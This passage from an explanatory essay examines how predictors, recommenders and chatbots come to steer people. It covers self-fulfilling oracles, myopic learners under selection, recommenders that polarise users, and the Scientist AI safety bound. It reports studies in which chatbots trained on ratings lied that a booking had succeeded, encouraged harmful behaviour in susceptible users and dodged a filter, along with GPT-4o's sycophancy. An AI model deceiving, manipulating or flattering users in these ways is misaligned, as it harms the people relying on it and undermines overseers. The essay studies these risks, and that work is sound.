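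Heitzig objects that a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, even though the people asking know they will read it. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard people work and how much money the startup gets. In his numerical version, the startup has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, so a counterfactual oracle would report 0.4. By his formula for people's reactions, this report would discourage them enough to lower the chance to about 0.31, so the founder would be misinformed.

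The objection is a good one if the founder wants to know her actual chances, but it works less well for warnings. Holtman observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. Engineers who ask about a dam need to know that it will probably fail if nobody repairs it, even though telling them makes failure unlikely. A self-consistent forecast would have to state a risk just high enough to prompt the repairs that reduce it to that level, so it would not tell the engineers how likely the dam is to fail without repairs.

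The founder faces another difficulty, because three different forecasts are self-consistent. Her startup's chance of success will be 0.1 if the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 if it announces 0.8, and 0.9 if it announces 0.9. The 0.8 forecast is unstable, because a forecast slightly above or below it produces a chance even further from 0.8. The founder's question doesn't determine which of the three numbers the oracle should report, so whichever it reports, it makes a decision about her company on other grounds.

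### What could favour one answer over another

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, several people argue about a machine that makes predictions on request. An intern argues that more than one prediction may be self-fulfilling and that the machine will have to choose among them somehow. Other characters have other theories of what the machine will do, and the story doesn't prove any of them right. Heitzig's startup makes it possible to work through some of the arguments.

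The scoring rule may determine which self-consistent forecast the oracle announces. Suppose the developers count success as 1 and failure as 0, and penalise the squared difference between the outcome and the announced chance. If announcing a chance *p* makes the true chance *p*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for 0.1, 0.16 for 0.8 and 0.09 for 0.9. An oracle that minimised the penalty would avoid 0.8, because it leaves the outcome more uncertain. It would be indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9, even though the startup would probably fail in the first case and succeed in the second.

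The oracle could do better still by exaggerating. Under Heitzig's formula, announcing 0 gives the startup a 0.05 chance, and announcing 1 gives it a 0.95 chance. Both forecasts are wrong, but each has an expected penalty of 0.05, lower than that of any of the three self-consistent answers. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so an honest forecast minimizes the expected penalty as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, an oracle that takes this into account can gain by steering people towards actions that make the outcome more certain.

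All this assumes an oracle that compares answers by their effects. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor would not do this by default. He imagined being a famous stock analyst about to call a company overvalued. The analyst realises that his column will make investors sell, so he looks for something to write that will still be true after they read it. A forecasting program whose data doesn't include its own forecast doesn't do this extra search unless somebody adds it.

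Demski's mathematician makes the related point that a system which adjusts its predictions to match past observations may never settle on a self-fulfilling one. If drivers stay home whenever the announced chance of a jam is at least one half, the system could announce 0.8, observe 0.2, announce 0.2, observe 0.8, and so on forever.

In the startup case, however, the same simple rule does settle. An oracle could advise a long series of similar founders, starting with a forecast of 0.4 and then always forecasting the success rate that followed its previous forecast. Its forecasts would run 0.40, 0.31, 0.23 and 0.17, and approach 0.1. If it had started above 0.8, they would have approached 0.9. Nothing in this oracle favours failure, and it does not model the effect of its forecasts, yet it leads the founders to the worst of the three self-consistent outcomes because it started at 0.4.

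Vanessa Kosoy, replying to John_Maxwell, described a model in which the drift has a fixed direction. A predictor announces one of two outcomes, A or B. An announcement of A comes true 99 percent of the time, and an announcement of B always does. The predictor assumes that each outcome has a constant frequency, estimates that frequency from experience, and announces each outcome as often as it expects it to happen. If it announces B half the time, B happens 50.5 percent of the time, so its estimate for B rises and it announces B more often. Kosoy argues that it ends up always announcing B. So a predictor can come to favour the more reliable prophecy without searching for it or modelling the effects of its announcements.

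The predictor in this model learns from outcomes that its own announcements helped cause. Lukas Finnveden thought this explained his disagreement with John_Maxwell, who was thinking of a predictor trained on a fixed set of past cases that its forecasts could not affect. Finnveden expected training to favour versions that find self-fulfilling answers if developers correct the predictor using what happens after each live forecast. Demski added that people can supply some of the optimisation. Someone who often does what the machine predicts becomes more predictable, and the machine learns to repeat the predictions that worked best as suggestions.

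A predictor might also go through these steps internally. A follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a predictor that simulates a world containing another predictor, which simulates another, and so on. The innermost one crashes and gives no answer. Each predictor further out predicts the effect of the answer from the one inside it, which brings the forecast a step closer to being self-consistent. In the startup example, this would give the same sequence of forecasts from 0.40 downwards, but the founders would see only the last one.

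The economist in Demski's story compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders earn money by correcting the current odds. This suggests a pressure opposite to Kosoy's. Suppose a trader can make either of two events happen, and a share in an event pays $1 if it occurs. Buying a share in the likely event at 90 cents earns 10 cents, while buying one in the unlikely event at 2 cents earns 98. If the parts of a predictor competed for credit in this way, a part that could influence events would do best by causing those that the others thought unlikely. Whether a predictor drifts towards predictable or surprising outcomes therefore depends on how its training allots credit, not just on whether it rewards accuracy.

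The strangest suggestion came from Bunthut, another commenter on John_Maxwell's post. Suppose the predictor believes that the machine on the desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Somebody asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how much effort they put into protecting the records, which depends on the number the machine gives them. The predictor works out that a low number would be self-fulfilling and would make people buy more paper, and so more paperclips. It expects the machine to give the low number, so it gives that number itself, and the number proves correct. The predictor only reports what it believes, but its outputs match those of a machine with the goal of maximizing paperclips, and no observation contradicts the belief. Bunthut does not explain how a predictor would acquire this belief,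 so the example shows only that making accurate predictions would not correct it.

### Taking away the choice

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, since they consult it to act on them. He wants to remove the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers. Under his proposal, it reports a set of probabilities, and a rule the designers fix in advance determines the set.

Somebody who hears a set of probabilities may settle on any part of it and act on that part. Heitzig's rule therefore requires the set to contain exactly those chances that could result from people adopting some part of it, including the empty part, which stands for no answer. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition. A looser rule would require only that the chance resulting from the announcement lie somewhere in the announced set. Both 0.1 on its own and 0.9 on its own pass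 that test, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0 to 1 also passes, but it would give the founder no information.

The oracle can build the set starting from an empty one. With no answer, the startup's chance is 0.4, so the oracle adds 0.4 to the set. Acting on 0.4 changes the chance to 0.31, so the oracle adds that too. Acting on both numbers gives 0.27, and the process continues in the same way. Because adding a number to the set can add possible reactions but never remove any, the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists.

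For the startup, the smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with isolated values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because a process that starts at 0.4 never rises past 0.8. Heitzig also describes a more even-handed rule that requires the set to include every self-consistent number, which gives everything from 0.10 to 0.90.

The oracle has no choice to make under either rule, but which rule the designers adopt matters a lot to the founder. In Heitzig's example, people react to the midpoint of the announced range, and a wide range unsettles them, which pulls the result back towards 0.4. By his formula, the startup's chance is about 0.41 if the oracle announces the wide range, but about 0.22 if it announces the smaller set, roughly half of what it would have been if the founder had never asked.

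Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision. The designers make it before anyone asks a question, so a capable oracle can't adjust it to favour an outcome in a particular case. He offers the rule as a possible tie-breaker for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would predict without acting. Its designers also have to deal with self-fulfilling answers.

The oracle might still influence the result through its estimates. To apply the rule, it has to predict how people would react to every set it might announce, but only its prediction for the set it announces can be checked against a real outcome. Heitzig lists estimating the other reactions as an open problem. If the oracle's estimate of how founders respond to good news is biased, it could follow the rule exactly and still report a set that discourages them.

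## Recommenders and chatbots trained on people's reactions

A recommender's assigned channel is a ranked list of articles, videos or products, and a chatbot's is text. Developers often train both on how people respond, for example by rewarding a recommender for clicks or a chatbot for answers that users rate highly. Either system can raise its score by serving the tastes people already have. It may also be able to do so by changing the people, much as a forecaster can become more accurate by bringing about what it predicts. Researchers have run training experiments to test whether systems learn to change people when nobody has asked them to.

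### Incentives that training hides or reveals

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the system's score. They call it "revealed" if the learning procedure would teach the system that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and "hidden" if it would not. A system "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way.

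Suppose a news recommender is scored on how well it predicts clicks, and some readers are harder to predict than others. Its accuracy would rise if the unpredictable readers left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. But if training scores each recommendation only on the click that follows, it doesn't reward recommendations for making a reader leave weeks later, and the incentive stays hidden. The recommender may still drive readers away by accident, because hiding the incentive removes a reason for the behaviour but doesn't prevent it.

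The causal diagrams discussed earlier can show that an incentive may be present. Krueger and colleagues asked which training procedures reveal such an incentive, and in particular whether a myopic objective reliably keeps it hidden.

### A myopic learner inside a selection loop

They built very simple tasks in which a learner could give up some reward now to gain more later. In one, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and adds a full point to the next. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, while always defecting earns −1/2. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current round counted. Defecting is then always better by half a point, so a myopic learner should defect.

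With ordinary training, the learners almost never cooperated. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring 20 percent with copies of the highest-scoring 20 percent. Many learners now cooperated, although the rewards were the same and each learner's objective was still myopic. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates, and when selection happened more often, which gives the loop more chances to copy that learner.

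The outer loop compared learners only on their reward in the last round of each interval. But that reward depends on the learner's previous move, and a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round. A steady cooperator scores 0 and a steady defector −1/2, so the cooperator survives. This can happen even when the loop selects after every round. Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that added up the rewards over each interval, and it produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. They concluded that selection can reveal the incentive either by covering a longer period or through the correlation between a learner's current and previous moves.

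A forecasting task gave similar results. The learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, this raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. Ordinary learners predicted zero, while learners in large populations under selection often predicted more than 0.5.

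One learner failed even without an outer loop. It used a form of Q-learning that estimated the value of each move by averaging the rewards that move had earned. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time. Because it tended to repeat its moves, it mostly defected right after defecting, which lowered its estimate for defection until the two moves looked about equally good. It learned to cooperate only from a contrived start, with an artificial memory of a bad defection and a first round that followed cooperation. Otherwise it always defected. In these tasks, a myopic objective usually produced a myopic system but did not guarantee one.

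The remedy they tested, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the task after every round, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although learners in populations of ten still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when selection happened every round.

In a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article, showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty recommenders trained with selection became accurate sooner than twenty trained without it, but their readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. This extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. Context swapping, which rotated the recommenders between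 copies of the service, did not noticeably reduce it. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies become less alike over time, so a recommendation that suits one copy's readers may not suit another's.

In the simulation, recommendations were certain to change readers, so the experiment shows only that selection increased the change. The models were also tiny by present standards. The lasting result came from the game, where changing the training procedure altered the learners' behaviour while the stated objective stayed the same.

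### Recommenders that change what people want

Many developers deliberately reward recommenders for long-term engagement, which gives the system credit for changes in its users. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles in a row and scores a point for each click. It picks each article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the others. Drawing on research into polarisation, they made users more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing the other side's, up to a maximum chance of 0.75.

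If the program shows this user only left-wing articles, it will get about 12 clicks on average. Suppose ten right-wing articles would raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 0.75. Showing those ten first would get about 1 click, and the remaining 20 articles would get 15, for a total of 16. A recommender that maximized only the chance of the next click would never show the right-wing articles, because each one gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing article would at the start.

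The trained program found a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence working out the user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles for the second quarter and left-wing articles after that, and did the reverse for right-wing users. It gave centrists centrist articles because it had no useful way to polarise them. It used the same strategy on user profiles that were not in its training.

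A simple program that chose sources at random for the first third of the sequence, then stuck with whichever had received the most clicks, scored about as well as the polarising strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced systems that polarised people, although a fairly harmless alternative was available.

They also propose a test for whether a recommender exploits its influence. The test compares the recommender with one trained the same way in an imagined world where recommendations cannot change anybody's preferences. If the two would make different recommendations, the actual recommender is exploiting its influence. If they would make the same recommendations, any effect on people's preferences is a side effect.

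*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one. The simulated users behaved more predictably when they held certain preferences, so encouraging those preferences could improve a recommender's results. The long-horizon recommender shifted most users towards one such set of preferences, and the myopic one shifted them the same way, but less strongly.

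Total engagement was 7.49 with the long-horizon recommender and 5.71 with the myopic one. Carroll and colleagues then scored the same content by the preferences users had at the start. The long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99, so users of the more engaging system gained nothing from it by their original tastes.

The researchers next trained a long-horizon recommender that also earned credit for content that suited users' original preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. Its score by the original preferences rose to 6.21, but engagement fell to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30 percent, which a company that earns its money from engagement might consider large. The added credit can also work against users' interests, since people sometimes change their tastes for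 good reasons.

Both studies are early demonstrations with simulated users. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which the system would act on its incentive, and they noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind occurs in practice. The simulations show that standard training can lead a system to change people when it has a way to do so and is rewarded for it, but they can't show how often real platforms meet those conditions.

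### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a ranked list does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers picked out the conversations with the best and worst ratings, then adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the best ones more likely and those like the worst ones less likely.

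Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another setting, users talked about problems such as smoking, gambling or violent impulses, as they might with a therapist. The researchers divided them into susceptible users, who gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, and others, who preferred sound advice. The chatbot received background notes on each person, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful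 behaviour in them while advising everyone else appropriately. It still did so when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible, so other cues were enough to tell the groups apart.

Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but had little effect on the harmful replies, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. The researchers also had a different model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned instead to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

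These conversations lasted only one or two replies, so the objective was myopic, meaning that it counted nothing beyond the current episode. This did not prevent deception, because the deception was rewarded before the episode ended. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbot did not become noticeably more harmful. For recommenders, by contrast, the worst behaviour depended on rewards that arrived much later.

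Some of the chatbot's written reasoning sounds like deliberate manipulation. When the researchers let it reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

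The study's main weakness is that it used simulated users instead of real ones, and the researchers had instructed them in ways that rewarded harmful replies. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough for the problem to arise. The results also held for other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, though all of these models are now old.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Something similar but milder happened in April 2025 to ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on April 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

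The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new reward, so the ratings probably contributed, but this has not been established.

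OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, but none tested specifically for sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both the trial and the reward.

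GPT-4o is a less clear case of steering people than the booking experiment. A false claim that a ticket is booked earns a good rating by making the user believe something untrue, whereas flattery can earn one because people already enjoy it. By the test that Kasirzadeh and Evans propose, the flattery might have emerged even if the model's replies could not change anyone's preferences. The update could still have influenced people by encouraging them to act on impulse, but training did not necessarily select for that effect.

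In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people later regret. But the recommender simulations suggest that a system rewarded for a user's satisfaction next month can also gain by making that user easier to satisfy. According to Fortune (2025), outside experts saw no easy fix and considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem.

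Later work suggests that ratings are only part of the explanation. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer had error rates about 7.6 percentage points higher on ordinary prompts and 11 points higher on prompts that included a user's belief. A developer who wants only a friendlier tone may therefore get a model that is also more likely to agree with users' mistakes.

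*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used posts from two Reddit forums and found that models were more sycophantic when the context was emotional. It describes this as a strategic adjustment to keep users engaged, but the finding doesn't support so strong a claim, since a model could also have learned from human writing to agree with upset people. *Position* (2026), an essay calling for models optimised for well-being, attributes sycophancy more to training and argues that it is predictable whenever the people who rate answers reward affirmation.

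Personalisation could make the problem worse. Paid raters are hard to exploit individually because the model usually knows nothing about them. A chatbot with a memory, however, may know its user well. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but warns that such systems might gradually shift what users want in commercially or politically useful directions. It presents this as a possibility, not an observed effect.

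### Whether rewarded influence answers the question

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they reveal a spontaneous drive. Developers rewarded clicks and good ratings, and training produced systems that got them, much as Drexler would expect. Each prisoner's dilemma learner, for example, had a policy consisting of a single adjustable number that set how likely it was to defect. Something that simple could not want a better future, and the outer loop merely kept the numbers that scored well.

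The reply is that these systems had a task but no instruction to influence anyone. Krueger and colleagues argue that a performance measure specifies only the ends, while the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means. No one told the booking assistant to lie, and OpenAI's published principles for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

The two positions are compatible, and the sceptic's explanation is probably right, though incomplete. It predicts that influence will appear where training rewards it, and in the forms training rewards. None of these systems looked for an output beyond its recommendations or its text, so they offer no evidence that a recommender or chatbot would try to escape its assigned channel.

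The explanation is less reassuring for developers, who often can't tell in advance what their training will reward. OpenAI, for example, approved several changes that had each looked like an improvement. Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour learned on one topic consistently carried over to related topics, and often to different kinds of conversation. A developer who removed the faulty ratings from one part of a product could still find the same behaviour in another.

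## A predictor trained so that its effects never count

Recommenders and chatbots learned to influence people because training rewarded the results. A system might also acquire goals by imitation, without any reward for influence. Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict the next word of text that people wrote, and most of those people wanted something. To predict a negotiator's next line, the model has to work out what the negotiator wants and how he would try to get it.

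On one view, the model still has no goals. At this stage its score depends only on matching existing text, so changing the world can't improve that score. The model can represent a swindler's plans, as a crime novelist does, without having any plans of its own.

The worry arises when people use the predictions. Suppose a shop uses a model trained on thousands of sales transcripts to write its replies to customers. If the most likely next line is one that pressures the customer, the model will pressure the shop's customers. If the model's text can also place orders, the predicted salesperson can spend money. It makes little difference to the customer whether the goal of making a sale belongs to the model or to the salesperson it predicts.

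Imitation also limits the danger. A model that copies salespeople should pressure customers about as often and as skilfully as those salespeople did, whereas Omohundro's goal-directed system would use whatever worked best. This limit weakens if developers later reward the model for making sales, because training would then strengthen whichever copied habits produced them.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that imitation could explain some misbehaviour that doesn't seem to serve a user's goal. Their example is peer preservation, in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect another AI. A system pursuing only its task would have no obvious reason to take that risk, but one that imitates human writing might, because people in that writing often protect their friends. The explanation is plausible, but Lu and Bengio don't test it against others, such as habits a model picks up in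 later training.

### Claims as evidence

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system intended to explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, several of whom work at Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, argued in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that training would be unlikely to make such a system dangerous. The core of the design is a predictor that takes a question and returns a probability, and that probability is its assigned channel.

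The first precaution concerns the training data. A conventional language model learns to continue a text whether or not its claims are true. For Scientist AI, software would first turn nearly every text into a record that someone claimed something, with the source and date. One record might be that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record would be true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

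The predictor must separately learn to judge whether a claim is true. For each record that someone claimed *X*, a second trained model, the Explainer, must propose "*X* is true" as a possible explanation, and the predictor assigns it a probability. Because one fact can explain what thousands of people wrote in different languages, Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour explanations based on facts over a separate account of what each source tends to say. They present this as an assumption that developers would have to test.

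*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that training on human data leads back to an AI that can play a malicious character. The records are meant to prevent this by presenting a line such as "nobody will ever switch me off" as something a character said, which the predictor has to explain but never has to continue.

The predictor would still be able to continue a text, however. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should lose none of a language model's predictive power, because a user could ask how likely each possible next word is. By asking enough of these questions, someone could rebuild an ordinary language model, including the characters it imitates. With the records, a user has to set up imitation deliberately, which is better than having it as the default.

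### A target that ignores consequences

The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a fixed starting assumption and the recorded evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. After three heads in a row, the posterior probability that it is two-headed is 8/9, regardless of what anyone wants to do with the coin. The predictor minimizes the training objective only if it answers every question with the posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, though an honest answer can still be wrong if the evidence is thin or misleading.

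Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal depends on what the predictor's published answers cause in the world. The rule covers the objective, the procedure that adjusts the network, and the choice among saved versions. A company that released three versions and kept the one with the happiest users would break the rule, even if it never trained on their feedback. The choice among versions matters because, in Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, copying the best-scoring learners was enough to bring out behaviour that the learners' own objective penalised.

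Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the predictor can forecast its own effects. For example, people can ask how likely a startup is to succeed if they publish a forecast of 0.4. Training scores the answer against the posterior, not against what later happens to the startup. If several forecasts would prove correct once published, separate software chooses among them by a rule that people have inspected, such as taking the one with the lowest risk of harm.

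A commenter on a LessWrong post of the 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, objected that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself. The commenter argued that any mismatch between its model and reality could then produce the equivalent of lasting goals, even without hidden goals or inaccurate predictions. Bunthut's predictor, which made a paperclip-friendly prophecy because it expected the machine on the desk to make one, fits this description. The 2026 design addresses that case by specifying in each question what the machine announces, so the predictor's beliefs about what the machine would tend to announce don't affect the reply.

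An example from the 2026 paper shows that accuracy alone would not rule out steering. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. If the predictor announces a chance between 1/4 and 3/4 that the marker will move right, that becomes the actual chance, so every announcement in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to +10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. Starting from zero, the marker would take 20 turns on average to get there.

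Bengio and colleagues use a symmetry to rule this out. A consequence-invariant predictor must give the same answers after any swap of future events that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. In the example, the swap exchanges left and right, so a predictor that announces 3/4 at −3 must announce 1/4 at +3. The predictor heading for +10 announces 3/4 at both, so it fails this requirement.

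A predictor that pushes the marker towards zero passes the test, because its announcements are already symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist in the world. They prove that the exact posterior satisfies all of them, but a partly trained network almost certainly won't. They therefore require the training process to treat a predictor and its mirror image alike.

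### The guardrail

Software called the scaffold releases or withholds each answer. It queries the predictor for the probability of some specified harm if people receive the answer, and the probability if they don't. It then converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold, the scaffold withholds it.

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.001 to 0.002, because the log-odds would rise by 0.69. It would release an answer that raised the chance from 0.5 to 0.6, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.41, even though the second answer adds a hundred times as much risk. Designers would need to set a much lower threshold where the background risk is high.

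Small increases can also add up. If ten answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.4, together they would raise its probability from 0.001 to about 0.05, even though each answer would have passed the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the released answers stay within a total limit, even when the predictor is perfectly honest. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which would be false if engineers were asking about a cracked dam.

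The guardrail relies on the same predictor whose answers it checks. A predictor that systematically underestimated harm would make the guardrail ineffective, and the safety argument is mainly about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

### The bound

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm, over the whole period of use, by more than a limit the designers choose. They sort all possible predictors into bands by loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers lie from the posterior. Two predictors in the same band are about equally inaccurate, but their errors may fall on entirely different questions. The bound is:

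P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band among the random networks from which training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

Suppose, for illustration, that R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 10³. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most 10⁻⁶. For example, suppose training ends in one band with probability 0.7 and in another with probability 0.3, and the dangerous fractions in these bands began at 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰. Training can multiply each fraction by at most C_bad, to 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. The overall probability is therefore at most 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.3 × 10⁻⁷, or 7.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the bound. The same reasoning holds at every step of training, so it also covers a predictor deployed before training has finished.

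The proof needs little more than this addition, and the argument depends on the reasons for thinking that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate either factor and say that neither can be computed directly in practice. If C_bad were 10⁸ instead of 10³, the bound would allow a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous predictor.

The bound also measures harm by the posterior, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain no evidence that a chemical is toxic, even a perfectly trained predictor and its guardrail will miss the danger, and the theorem won't count the resulting harm.

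### Why both factors should be small

The case for a small R_shell is that the harms in question require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes its users more vulnerable, with the predictor as its guardrail. To cause severe harm, the predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

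An appendix makes the same point with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one direction for every possible question. Arrows in the same band have about the same length but point in different directions. If there are a million directions, 10,000 of them matter for the harm, and an arrow is equally likely to point any way, then on average 1 percent of its squared length lies in the directions that matter. By the appendix's formula, fewer than one arrow in 10⁸⁴⁹ has 2 percent or more there.

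Errors in real networks are correlated because a network uses the same internal features to answer many questions. If a network represents slow psychological harm poorly, that one weakness could produce all 10,000 mistaken approvals. If one network in a hundred had it, the dangerous fraction would be about 10⁻² instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and they acknowledge in the appendix that dangerous networks might no longer be rare if harmful errors lie in directions where networks commonly vary. Whether R_shell is small therefore depends on how often dangerous errors share a cause, which can't be determined from the two calculations.

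In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors, so one is unlikely to emerge by accident. But accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them anyway because the objective leads towards them. The rarity of dangerous predictors is therefore reassuring only if nothing in training leads towards them too, that is, if C_bad is small.

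Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect that training won't increase the fraction of predictors that are dangerous. Training never rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about, so it doesn't directly favour the few predictors that would cause a particular harm. The dangerous fraction could still grow if those predictors happened to share a property that training does favour, such as learning quickly. Turner warned against predicting what training will produce by counting possible goals, and the warning applies equally when the count looks reassuring.

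Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers take predictors with about the same loss and check whether anything the training procedure can detect, such as the size of its corrections, helps to identify the ones that fail a stand-in test for danger. If so, C_bad may be large.

### An optimiser inside the network

An inner optimiser is a part of a trained network that searches for outputs that serve a goal of its own. Training for accuracy might produce one if hard questions require the network to plan its own calculations, as Gwern suggested about planners. The goal could arise without being rewarded itself, as long as it came with the ability that training rewarded.

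Bengio and colleagues reply that sustained harm needs a pattern of mistaken safety judgements, and that such patterns are rare within each band, whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy. They add that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over time.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because an inner optimiser is a shared cause that would make many errors correlated. The absence of memory only partly prevents this, since the same network answers every question and can follow the same policy each time without remembering earlier answers. The bound would still hold, but C_bad would be large if such an optimiser tended to arise along with accuracy.

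A careful optimiser might also lose very little accuracy. Bengio and colleagues require training to include a meaningful share of questions about harm. Suppose that share is 1 percent, and the optimiser misjudges one in 10,000 of those questions. It then errs on one in a million of all training questions, which adds at most 10⁻⁶ to the average squared error. Training would push only weakly against these errors. More training on harm questions would strengthen this pressure, provided the questions included the rare situations in which the optimiser would misreport.

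### Knowledge the predictor doesn't report

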